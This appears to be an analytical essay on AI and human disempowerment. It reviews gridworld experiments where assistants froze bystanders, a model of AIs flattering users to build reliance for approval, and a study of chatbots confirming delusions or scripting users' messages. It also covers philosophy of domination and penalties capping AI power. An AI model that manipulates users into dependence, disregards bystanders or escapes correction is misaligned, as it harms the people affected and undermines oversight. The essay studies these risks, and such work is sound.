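Even that penalty would be zero if the AI learned what residents wanted in some other way, such as by reading their messages. Suppose it then gives those who want a clinic a 50 percent chance of getting one, and those who don't a 90 percent chance of avoiding it. Both goals are as attainable as before, whether or not anyone petitions. Residents' wishes still affect the result, but only through the AI's interpretation of them, which residents can't correct if it's wrong.

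### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues tested whether an AI that tries to help one person would reduce someone else's influence. They built simulated 5-by-5 grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walked towards their own goals, and boxes could block their way. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability.

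Assistants were trained with two objectives. One rewarded the assistant for increasing the user's empowerment, and the other for helping the user reach the goal it inferred. Neither gave any weight to the bystander. A layout counted as disempowering if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Aim: user's empowerment | Aim: user's inferred goal |
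|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rate of disempowerment did not rise steadily with capability. Among assistants that aimed to empower the user, those that could move any box disempowered the bystander less often than those that could move only nearby ones, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The assistant's objective made a statistically significant difference only for the two most capable kinds of assistant.

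The 96 percent came from assistants that froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other objective gave assistants less reason to freeze the bystander, because it estimated the user's empowerment by assuming the bystander would move at random.

Assistants that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, and an assistant that could have moved the box left it in place because the user never needed to go to that corner. Leaving the box there counts as disempowerment if the assistant is compared with one that acts randomly, which would sometimes have moved the box, but not if it is compared with one that does nothing.

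The middle rates are hard to interpret. The definition counts any fall in empowerment, however small, so an assistant whose side effects were as often good as bad could score around 50 percent. The 96 percent rate is much stronger evidence of harm, and the 27 percent rate suggests that this assistant usually left the bystander at least as well off as a random assistant did.

Yang and colleagues also proved a condition under which the bystander must lose overall. Suppose certain actions help the user but make the bystander lose at least 0.2 bits each time, and the assistant chooses them ten more times per episode than the random assistant would. The bystander loses at least 2 bits from those extra actions. If everything else the assistant does gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander still loses at least 0.5 bits overall. This is close to simple arithmetic, but it explains why the same layout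 can be harmless with one objective and harmful with another.

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. A further 110 layouts required an agent to fetch a key before it could score by reaching its goal. In 106 of them, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. Rewarding the sum instead significantly raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106, it also raised the bystander's reward and lowered the user's. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the user's benefit to give up. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need information about what each of them can do.

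The people in these worlds were path-planning programs that never changed their behaviour. A real bystander might complain, bargain or take a different route, and a real user might tell the assistant to stop. The researchers also measured empowerment more crudely than they defined it. They varied the bystander's first move, let every agent, including the assistant, move at random, and recorded where the bystander was three steps later. This method detects an assistant that has walled the bystander in, but it could miss one that waits for each move and then undoes it, which is closer to the AI that ignores petitions.

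### Advice that people are free to ignore

An AI that can only give advice seems to leave people's options alone, since they can always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, analysed what happens if people gradually stop ignoring it. In the model, a person follows the AI's advice in a fraction ε of decisions and otherwise does what they had planned. After each message, the fraction becomes

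new ε = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, as flattery might, and δ is how fast reliance fades.

The person's power is the most value they can guarantee themselves whatever the AI says, so it is a worst-case measure. Oberman proved that it never rises as ε rises, provided the AI can recommend anything the person could do. If an AI gives excellent advice throughout, people's expected options may improve while the value they can guarantee falls.

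The main result concerns when an AI has a reason to build reliance. The AI's reward is the user's approval. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it costs c in approval now, but Oberman assumes that people who rely on the AI more also rate it more highly. Approval in later rounds therefore rises by α for each unit of ε. If γ is the weight the AI puts on the next round compared with this one, building reliance pays only if

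γ > c ÷ (αη + c(1 − δ)).

In Oberman's example, c is 0.1, α is 1, η is 0.01, γ is 0.95 and reliance doesn't fade. The AI loses 0.1 by sending its first reliance-building message, which then raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. If the AI's influence is reset to zero after 15 rounds, the discounted gains total about 0.097, slightly less than the loss. If the reset comes after 16 rounds, they total about 0.102, so the AI's best strategy changes to include sending the message.

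The change at 16 rounds does little damage by itself, because only one such message is worth sending and ε reaches just 0.01. Without resets, the AI would keep going for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice in about 47 percent of decisions. Each round the person chooses between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0, and the AI's ordinary advice always favours the easy one. The value they can guarantee would therefore fall from 1 to about 0.53 per round.

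These numbers are a reason not to check an AI's influence only once, before deployment. The person starts with no reliance and would pass any such check, but the conversation then changes the quantity that the check found safe. An enforced cap on ε works better, though it may have to be very low. With γ at 0.95, Oberman's general guarantee with a 1 percent cap limits the loss to a fifth of everything the person could have attained, and with a 5 percent cap it guarantees nothing. In the two-task example, though, a 5 percent cap would limit the loss to 5 percent.

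Resetting the AI's memory can remove its incentive to build reliance, but a person who trusts it from the start may still follow it closely. Neither a cap nor a reset reverses what has already happened. If someone sold their house on bad advice, becoming less reliant on the AI afterwards doesn't get it back. Neither safeguard would address the gradual loss of skill, which the model doesn't include. Oberman notes that a reset makes the person less reliant on the AI but doesn't restore abilities that have weakened through disuse.

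The model treats people as more passive than they are. It assumes that people who don't follow the advice act as though they hadn't heard it. A real driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The assumption that reliance raises approval also needs evidence from real users.

### Evidence from chatbot use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when an AI confirms a delusion or scripts a message to a user's partner.

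Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgments appeared in between 0.01 and 0.1 percent, as did severe potential to distort actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

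The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 percent, users showed signs of having acted against their values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and later writing that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

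Some users relied on the AI so heavily that they asked it what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of positive ratings than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that approval and reliance go together, but it doesn't show that a user's approval rises as their reliance grows.

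A study of single conversations can't show whether dependence is growing, because it doesn't follow people across conversations. It also can't show how many people are affected. If the severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 53 percent chance of at least one severe case. If they all came from a few people whose every conversation was severe, more than 99.9 percent of users would have none.

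The definition also leaves out most of what matters for relative power. Sharma and colleagues measured what happened to users rather than what they could still do. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to perceive the world accurately or act on their values, and a transcript doesn't show whether a user could have managed without the AI. The study's low rates could therefore occur whether users depend on AI very little or a great deal.

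The study is also limited because its data came from one company's product and a Claude model did the classifying. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated, though a change in which users left ratings could explain this.

### When institutions stop needing people

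People can also lose power because others depend on them less. In Emerson's theory, citizens' power over a government equals the government's dependence on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and economies serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers, but AI could weaken those needs.

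Suppose taxes on wages supply 60 percent of a government's revenue. A general strike would threaten that revenue, so the government has a strong reason to keep workers reasonably satisfied. If AI takes over most work and the share falls to 5 percent, people have the same legal right to strike, but a strike threatens much less of the budget. The government could go on treating them as before, but it would have less to lose by treating them worse.

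States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. They need less tax from their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of governments with less reason to respond to their people. The comparison isn't decisive, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Security forces are a more worrying case. Rulers have always needed people to crush protests for them, and those people have sometimes refused. AI systems could carry out the same orders without the risk of refusal.

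Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, which is close to the opening puzzle, people may become richer than ever while having almost no influence over what the economy produces or where it is heading. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for resources. People without influence would have little means of preventing relative disempowerment from becoming absolute.

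### Would every human lose power?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the main case against this argument. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI, which doesn't pursue what people want, or end with a few humans holding power over everyone else. He estimated that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI was ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among humans.

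His economic argument is that income has to go to someone. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs could push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Rich humans would also be the main customers for culture, which would limit how far it could drift against human interests.

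This argument is strongest for people who own a lot. Davidson accepts that most people own little and could lose out badly. Even those with investments would be more exposed than they are now, because property is worth something only while a state enforces property rights. Someone who lives entirely on investments can't fall back on wages if they are stolen, as a worker who loses savings can.

Davidson's political argument is that the few people who run leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, strong reasons to keep control, and few others to coordinate with. One answer is that being formally in charge may not give them real control. Britain's government still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how it spends them. But it took a civil war against one king and the overthrow of another to reduce the monarchy's power, which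 suggests that rulers often see such a loss coming and resist.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, made a similar objection about everyone else, arguing that gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, as though societies would drift towards catastrophe with no organised opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so fear of losing power to AI could provoke strikes, new laws or serious conflict long before the loss was complete.

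Resistance is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but it is less effective the later it comes. Strikes and refusals to serve work because someone needs the people who take part. People can demand lasting protections while they still supply 60 percent of a government's revenue, but by the time they supply 5 percent, they may have only their votes and the goodwill of others. This also weakens Davidson's suggestion that society can deal with the problem as it emerges, because although a gradual loss gives people more time to understand the problem, their leverage shrinks in the meantime.

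It may matter little to an ordinary person whether an AI or a small human elite ends up in control. Either way, they can keep their income, home and vote while institutions lose their reasons to listen to them. Davidson's criticism matters more for deciding what to do, because a group of powerful humans calls for different safeguards than misaligned AI does.

### When is dependence harmless?

Almost everyone already depends on others for food, medicine and electricity. A surgeon who can't grow wheat has gained a great deal by studying surgery instead of farming, and farmers don't control them. Emerson's theory helps explain why no single farmer has much power over the surgeon. Thousands of others sell wheat, and farmers sometimes need surgery.

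A very capable AI might need little that people can provide, and seemingly separate AI suppliers might be copies of one system. If three independent suppliers each fail in 1 percent of years, all three fail in the same year about once in a million years. If they run on the same model and a single fault would stop them all, they could fail together once in a century. Copies that coordinated could also withhold their services together, which would be difficult for thousands of separate farmers.

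Rules can also make unequal dependence safe. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and shapes how the patient understands their own illness. This can harm the patient if the doctor doesn't act in the patient's interests, so doctors receive training in ethics. Patients can also complain, sue or see another doctor. Those protections work because other people can judge a doctor's decisions and enforce the rules, which would be harder with an AI that no human expert could match.

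People can hand over decisions without losing influence over them. Davidson argues that an aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because people are often mistaken about how to get what they want. Someone who hires a good lawyer can win cases they would have lost alone, and can still tell the lawyer to settle. To test whether a person has kept their influence, we can ask whether a different instruction would change the result, and whether the person could still dismiss the AI if it didn't. The residents who petitioned for a clinic did not pass this test, even when the AI built one.

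Some lost abilities are not worth keeping. Sharma and colleagues compare navigating by the stars with using satellite navigation, and few drivers would want to go back. A ship's crew might still want to know how to navigate by the stars if a satellite failure would leave them lost at sea. A backup is worth more when people need the service badly, would take a long time to replace it and would all lose it at once. By that standard, the town has a good reason to pay a few surgeons to stay in practice, even if the AI operates better than they do, and much less reason to pay for human chess teachers. Designers could also require an AI to plan for its own failure, so that people could take over.

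## Does an AI's greater power matter if it takes nothing away?

The residents depend on the AI that runs the town's farms and clinics, but it may never use that leverage and could serve them well for as long as it exists. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether its power would then do any harm. Some hold that people lose nothing unless their options shrink, while others hold that people are unfree whenever someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does.

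The disagreement became public in November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman have opposed this prospect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug.

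### The case for counting only options

Alexander Turner, who proposed non-obstruction, argues that people care about an event only if it changes their ability to get what they want. So if switching on an AI leaves every goal as attainable as before, people have no reason to mind it, even if it becomes a thousand times stronger.

Turner accepts that an AI does no harm if it hides somewhere, replaces the little energy it uses and never lets anyone correct it. Although nobody controls this AI, it leaves no one worse off. On Turner's account, being able to correct an AI is valuable because it usually protects people's other options.

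An AI's relative strength can still matter on this view, but only through its effect on people's options. Turner considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If people were far more intelligent than the AI, switching it on might hardly affect them, because it couldn't get in their way. For people as they are, the same AI would be a catastrophe.

The argument is hard to refute, partly because "what people want" can include almost anything. Suppose a woman wants to live where no machine could overrule her. A much stronger AI may make that impossible even if it never overrules her, so its power would be a loss under Turner's principle. Turner already excludes the goal of never switching on an AI, but anyone who also excludes the woman's goal needs a reason. Under the principle, whether relative power matters therefore depends on which goals should be protected.

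In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett objected that its definition of "disempowerment" doesn't distinguish a world where humans receive less than 1 percent of all income but live very well from one where they are poor.

### What happened to the aristocracy

In January 2025 Barnett replied to Kulveit and colleagues that the industrial revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence, yet few people now regret it. Barnett gives two reasons. The economy was growing, so individual aristocrats did not have to become worse off, and most other people gained. Aristocrats also had differing interests, and some became industrialists.

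Only the claim about individual aristocrats bears on whether a relative loss harms the people who suffer it. The gains to everyone else could justify harming the aristocrats, but they don't show that the aristocrats weren't harmed. Barnett uses those gains to argue that AI systems may be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If they are, he thinks people should let them grow and pursue their own goals peacefully and lawfully, as parents let their children.

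A class can lose relative power without losing anything else, but much depends on who controls the state afterwards. Many British landowning families kept their estates through most of the nineteenth century, while revolutionary governments in France and Russia seized nobles' land and killed some of its owners. The aristocracy also lost the power to command peasants, which few people would defend. An ordinary person who falls behind an AI gives up no such privilege and may become less able to protect what they have.

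### Safety among the strong

Barnett responds to the worry about protection by arguing that everyone already lives with a far stronger power, the rest of the world. If everyone else decided to kill one person and take their possessions, that person could do almost nothing to stop them. Most people don't live in fear of this, because the law protects them. Barnett thinks laws could protect humans from AI systems in the same way. People could then live off their property, as retirees do.

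Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. He also doubted that property would be enough, arguing that AIs could end up owning all the capital if they earn more on theirs than humans do.

People's share of capital can shrink while their wealth grows, so the point about capital is weaker than it looks. Suppose people and AIs each own half of all capital and reinvest everything they earn, people at 3 percent a year and AIs at 8 percent. After 50 years the human share has fallen to about 9 percent, but what people own has more than quadrupled. The AIs' greater wealth would make people worse off only through effects such as pushing up the price of land.

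The example of the chimpanzees is harder to answer. Laws protect a person from everyone else partly because everyone else doesn't act as a single agent. Millions of people would have to agree to rob someone, and each of them has reasons to keep a law that also protects them from robbery. AI systems might have similar reasons to respect property, since a law that let them rob humans could also let stronger AIs rob weaker ones. But a legal system can protect its members and leave others out. Many societies reliably enforced property rights among citizens while allowing those citizens to own slaves.

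### Freedom as non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers the main reason to think unused power matters. His theory comes from Roman republican thought, which contrasted a free person with a slave. A slave with an indulgent master might do as they liked, but only because the master allowed it.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that an agent dominates someone's choice if it can interfere with that choice more or less at will. An agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her speak at election time. For Pettit, she has latitude but is not free, because she speaks with the employer's permission.

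Not every such case is serious. Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. To pass what he calls the eyeball test, people need enough protection to look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. This protection need not be absolute. Law usually provides it, but social norms can sometimes restrain the powerful too.

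On this definition, a large gap in power is not itself domination. Even a fairly weak AI might dominate someone if it controlled their ventilator. Pettit distinguishes domination from having less power than someone else, which is one form of what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination. Kolodny's theory does not apply easily to AI, because he thinks subordination can exist only between individual human beings, so an AI's owner could subordinate people but the AI itself could not.

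Pettit's draft also helps with Barnett's comparison between AI and society. Kolodny objected that if mere power is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated, since other people could band together against them. Pettit replies that such a group could form, but until it does, no agent exists that could interfere. A powerful AI that already exists and knows what it can do is such an agent.

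Many separate AIs are a less clear case. Pettit describes a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a customer if each knows the others would back him up. He also counts a team as an agent if its members follow ready-made plans, as lifeguards do. Thousands of copies of one model might therefore dominate people if they could rely on each other's support, even if no single copy could do so alone.

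### Would a friendly superintelligence be a master?

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's earlier work to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow's objection is that the pets of kind owners are still pets. The argument runs roughly as follows:

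1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while another agent dominates them.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices without having to answer to them.
4. Even a friendly superintelligence could do this.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that a friendly superintelligence would not have to answer to people. According to Sparrow, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the powerful agent must justify what it does in terms that people accept, and they must be able to stop it if it fails to convince them. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but writers on superintelligence usually assume that a friendly AI could outwit any attempt to limit its power, even if it consulted people and took their advice.

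That is a fair assumption to use against people who already hold it, but it doesn't follow from intelligence alone. An AI could be a thousand times better than any human at mathematics and still be unable to stop a technician from switching it off. Other AI systems might also be able to restrain it on people's behalf. So the argument applies to an AI that nobody can restrain, and a large lead in capability is only one possible cause of that.

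Some researchers hope to build an AI that will never want to act against people. Sparrow replies that people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In Sparrow's view, they would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, and warns that an AI with permanently fixed aims could be stuck with a mistaken idea of what people want.

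The philosopher Gerald Gaus had already tested this view of freedom. He imagined a former Soviet general who secretly controls a nuclear missile and could launch it at any time. The general makes everyone less safe, but Gaus found it odd to conclude that he makes everyone less free. An AI that ran a town's bank, clinic and elections would be a better example for Sparrow, because it could interfere with almost any choice a resident made. The general can destroy a city but can't easily make one resident change jobs.

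Sparrow also predicts that people would try to please a superintelligence, much as dogs and cats please their owners to get fed, and would find it harder to plan while wondering how it might react. People would notice these losses even if the AI never acted. But the losses depend on people thinking the AI might turn against them, so they don't show that its power would matter if everyone rightly trusted it.

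Even if the other premises hold, freedom is only one good among several. Sparrow grants that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. So the argument gives a reason against building superintelligence, but someone with an incurable disease might reasonably think the benefits outweigh it.

### The comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and free from irrational influences. Swinburne infers that God is perfectly good, because God would always know the best action and nothing would stop God from taking it.

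Luck finds that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God. God's goodness doesn't give people control over what God does. Nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Sparrow also wondered whether something that could not want to harm people would count as an agent, but most believers think that God cannot want to do evil and still regard God as an agent. So anyone who wants God to exist has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

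Luck suggests changing the first one, so that people should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could rightly stop them. Luck imagines a future in which technology makes humanity decadent and fearful, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. An AI that can't act against human interests lets them do it, whereas an AI able to act against those interests prevents the slaughter. Luck thinks the second AI is better, although it dominates people. On this view, people should want an agent that leaves them as much freedom as it can while remaining able to interfere when that is right.

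Luck also draws on Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. The comparison has limits, some of which Luck acknowledges. Children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. They also grow up, and other adults can intervene if a parent is cruel, whereas a superintelligence might stay superior forever with nobody above it.

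The comparison with God will not persuade someone who would be glad to learn that no such being exists. It also assumes away the main practical difficulty, because Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas developers would have to make an AI good and then check whether they had succeeded. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent. The alien example is more persuasive, but it mainly shows that someone should be able to stop people from committing atrocities. A court can often do that while remaining answerable to others. Luck needs the harder case, where all of humanity has gone wrong and no human institution would help.

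If Luck is right, the character of the AI matters more than the size of its advantage. An essay published by Forethought similarly argues that people should worry mainly about handing decisions to the wrong kind of AI. It also argues that a good future would include some kind of handover, and the candidates it considers include AIs that roughly mirror human values.

### Does unused power make people less free?

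The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer agree with Pettit that a kind master can limit a slave's freedom, but they think a simpler idea of freedom explains why. On their view, a person is unfree to do something only if someone else makes it impossible.

Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, argues that threats reduce freedom on this view too, even though a person can always defy them. The victim of a bandit who demands "your money or your life" can keep the money, and can walk away alive, but can't do both, so the threat removes a combination of actions. How free someone is overall depends on how many combinations are open to them and how likely others are to block each one if they try it. Carter thinks it would be absurd to call two people equally free if one has a 99 percent chance of being prevented from doing something and the other has a 1 percent chance. So unused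 power still limits freedom, as long as there is some probability that its holder will use it.

Suppose an AI assigns jobs in a town, and a worker would like to criticise it. She has up to three options: criticise it and give up her job, stay silent and keep her job, or criticise it and keep her job. If there is a 90 percent chance that the AI would dismiss her for speaking out, she has only a 10 percent chance of having the third option, so her expected number of options is 2.1. If the chance of dismissal is 1 percent, the expected number is 2.99, and if it is zero, she has all three.

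The probability in this calculation is the chance of dismissal if she speaks. An AI that would dismiss every critic makes her less free even if she never says a word. If everyone in town is equally cautious, the AI will never have dismissed anyone for criticism. A penalty based on past dismissals would then miss the loss of freedom, but one based on what would happen if people spoke would detect it. The same reasoning covers much of Sparrow's worry about pleasing the AI, because people who must flatter it to stay safe don't have the option of staying safe without flattery.

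In 2008 Carter called the resulting claim the equivalent-judgements thesis. Supporters of the two definitions disagree about what freedom is, but they will give very similar answers when asked who is freer than whom, or whether someone's freedom has fallen.

Pettit rejects the explanation. As Goldwater describes the dispute, Pettit thinks slavery is unfreedom by its very nature, whereas Carter and Kramer think a slave's unfreedom depends on how likely the master is to interfere. In the 2026 draft, which answers Kolodny, Pettit says people have reason to worry about interference in proportion to its probability, and a separate reason to object to being in another agent's power, however unlikely interference is. Not all republicans go this far. Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free* presents republican freedom in terms of the risk of arbitrary interference.

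If an AI could do anything to people but would never interfere with them, whatever they did, Carter's account implies that it takes away no freedom, while Pettit's implies that it dominates everyone. Intuitions about slavery are a poor guide to this case because real masters die, run into debt and lose their tempers, and some of the unease about a kind master may come from these risks. An AI that was certain to stay kind would remove them, leaving only the objection to living by another's permission.

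The two accounts also imply different remedies. If only the probability matters, developers can protect people's freedom by giving an AI better aims. On Pettit's view, better aims would reduce only one of the two grounds for concern, so people would also need a way to check the AI, or the AI would need to have less power over them.

### Relative gains between states

Scholars of international relations had a similar argument about whether a state should mind if a partner gains more from cooperation than it does. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states do mind, because a partner that grows stronger today may be a threat tomorrow. He wrote a state's utility as

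U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's and k is how much it cares about the gap. Suppose a trade deal gives one state 5 and its partner 20. If k is 0.2, the first state values the deal at 2 and accepts it. If k is 0.5, it values the deal at −2.5 and refuses, even though the deal would make it richer. Grieco expected k to be higher with an old enemy than with an ally, and higher when gains are easy to convert into power.

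Robert Powell showed in 1991 that the same worry can arise even when states care only about their own absolute welfare. In his model, when the losses from war were small enough to make fighting worthwhile, a state that gained more from cooperation could later use its advantage to attack the other, and this risk could prevent them from cooperating. When the losses were too large, unequal gains did no harm.

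Something similar could happen between people and an AI. Suppose people own resources worth 50 to the AI. If it attacks, its chance of winning them is its share of the two sides' combined strength, and it loses 30 in the fighting whether or not it wins. When the sides are equally strong, the AI can expect to win 25, so it leaves people alone. Once it is twice as strong as they are, it can expect to win about 33, so it gains by attacking. But if it would lose 60 in the fighting, it never gains by attacking, even if it is a thousand times stronger.

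This suggests a middle position, that relative power matters when its holder can later use it to cause someone else an absolute loss. Turner could accept this, since the loss is still a loss of options. It explains why nobody in Canada needs to fear that Denmark's economy will grow faster, while a small country might fear the growth of a hostile neighbour. Mohseni's reply to Hanson also applies to Barnett's appeal to law, because the law protects people only while its penalties are large enough to deter the AI.

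An AI that wanted what people have could also use its advantage to take it without violence, through auctions, lawsuits and elections. The middle position still leaves out Pettit's objection to being in another's power. It also does not fully cover what Bales calls disenfranchisement, since humanity could lose its influence over the future of civilisation without anyone becoming poorer.

### What the AI's disposition changes

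How much an AI's power matters on the middle position depends on how likely the AI is to use it against people. In the town described earlier, the residents' average chance of attaining a goal was 0.50 while the AI behaved as forecast and 0.02 if it turned against them. If p is the probability that it turns, they can expect

0.50 − 0.48p.

The last column of the table covers the case where the residents instead keep enough human clinics, farms and legal protections to retain 0.40 against a hostile AI.

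| The AI's disposition | Chance that it is hostile | Residents' expected chance | The same, with protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to stay friendly | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unknown | 10% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Friendly now, with a 1% chance each year of turning hostile for good | 39% after 50 years | 0.31 | 0.46 |

If the AI is certain to stay friendly, its power takes no options away from the residents in this calculation. Pettit and Sparrow would still object that the residents live at its mercy, while Turner and Carter would not. But people can't be certain that an AI is friendly, and a hostile AI might have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win. Turner accepts that people will probably want to be able to correct an AI, because it is hard to know beforehand that it will leave their options intact.

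When an AI's disposition is unknown, its relative power determines how much people lose if they misjudge it. With a 10 percent risk, the residents' expected loss is about 0.05 if they are helpless and 0.01 if they can resist. Someone who cares only about options therefore has a reason to limit an AI's advantage or to give something up for protections. This reason weakens as evidence of the AI's good intentions improves.

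An AI whose aims may change is more dangerous than its present behaviour suggests, because small risks add up for as long as it stays in power. Even if it never rebels, its developer could retrain it, a government could take it over, or thieves could steal it and give it new instructions. Making its aims impossible to change would reduce these risks, but if the aims were slightly wrong, people couldn't correct them. They would also be stuck with an AI suited to what they wanted when they built it, even if they later wanted something else.

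## How could a penalty count relative power, and what would it cost?

A penalty could count relative power by comparing what an AI can do with what people can do. But such a rule discourages some changes that make everyone better off, because the AI may gain more from them than people do. Rules that guarantee people a minimum avoid this problem but have a different drawback. Several of the designs also need a number for the AI's power, and there may be no such number.

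### Four designs

A ratio or gap penalty grows as the AI's power increases relative to people's. A cap limits the AI's power to a fixed level, regardless of how much power people have. A worst-case floor guarantees a minimum that people could still attain if the AI acted against them, and a stand-alone floor guarantees a minimum they could attain if the AI were withdrawn.

The table gives invented figures for four changes these rules might have to deal with. As in the town example, each figure is an average chance of achieving a goal.

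| Situation | People's expected options | Stand-alone | Worst-case | The AI's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| People and the AI both use a discovery | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| People and the AI both lose abilities | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The AI takes over running the town | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| The AI grows where it cannot reach people | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

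Suppose the cap is 0.60, both floors are 0.40, and the ratio and the gap compare the AI's power with people's expected options.

| Change | Ratio or gap penalty | Cap | Worst-case floor | Stand-alone floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Penalised | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Both lose abilities | No penalty | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI runs the town | Penalised | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
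| AI grows out of reach | Penalised | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

Every rule disfavors the AI running the town, but only the floors forbid the change in which everyone loses power. They are also the only rules that allow the AI to become too powerful for people to match, as in Bales's scenario where AI systems settle the galaxy and leave Earth to humans.

All four rules can apply to the resulting situation, whoever caused it, so they could cover a developer's upgrade, which a penalty on the AI's own actions misses. Someone would still have to decide what happens when an upgrade breaks the rule. If the AI had to get back under a cap by itself, it would need to give up abilities that its developer had just paid for.

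### The levelling-down problem

The discovery raises people's power from 0.50 to 0.80 and the AI's from 0.50 to 0.95. The AI's power goes from 100 to 119 percent of people's, and the gap between them grows from 0 to 0.15, so a ratio rule and a gap rule both penalise the discovery. Neither rule penalises cutting both sides' power to 0.20, because the ratio stays at 1 and the gap at 0.

Derek Parfit called this kind of problem the levelling-down objection and used it in *Equality or priority* (1991) against the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view were right, making everyone equally badly off would be an improvement in one respect, which most people find unacceptable. Parfit contrasted this view with the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The priority view doesn't compare people with one another, so a larger gain for the AI would not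 count against the discovery.

Larry Temkin, who defends equality, replied in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection by denying an assumption its supporters usually make, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone.

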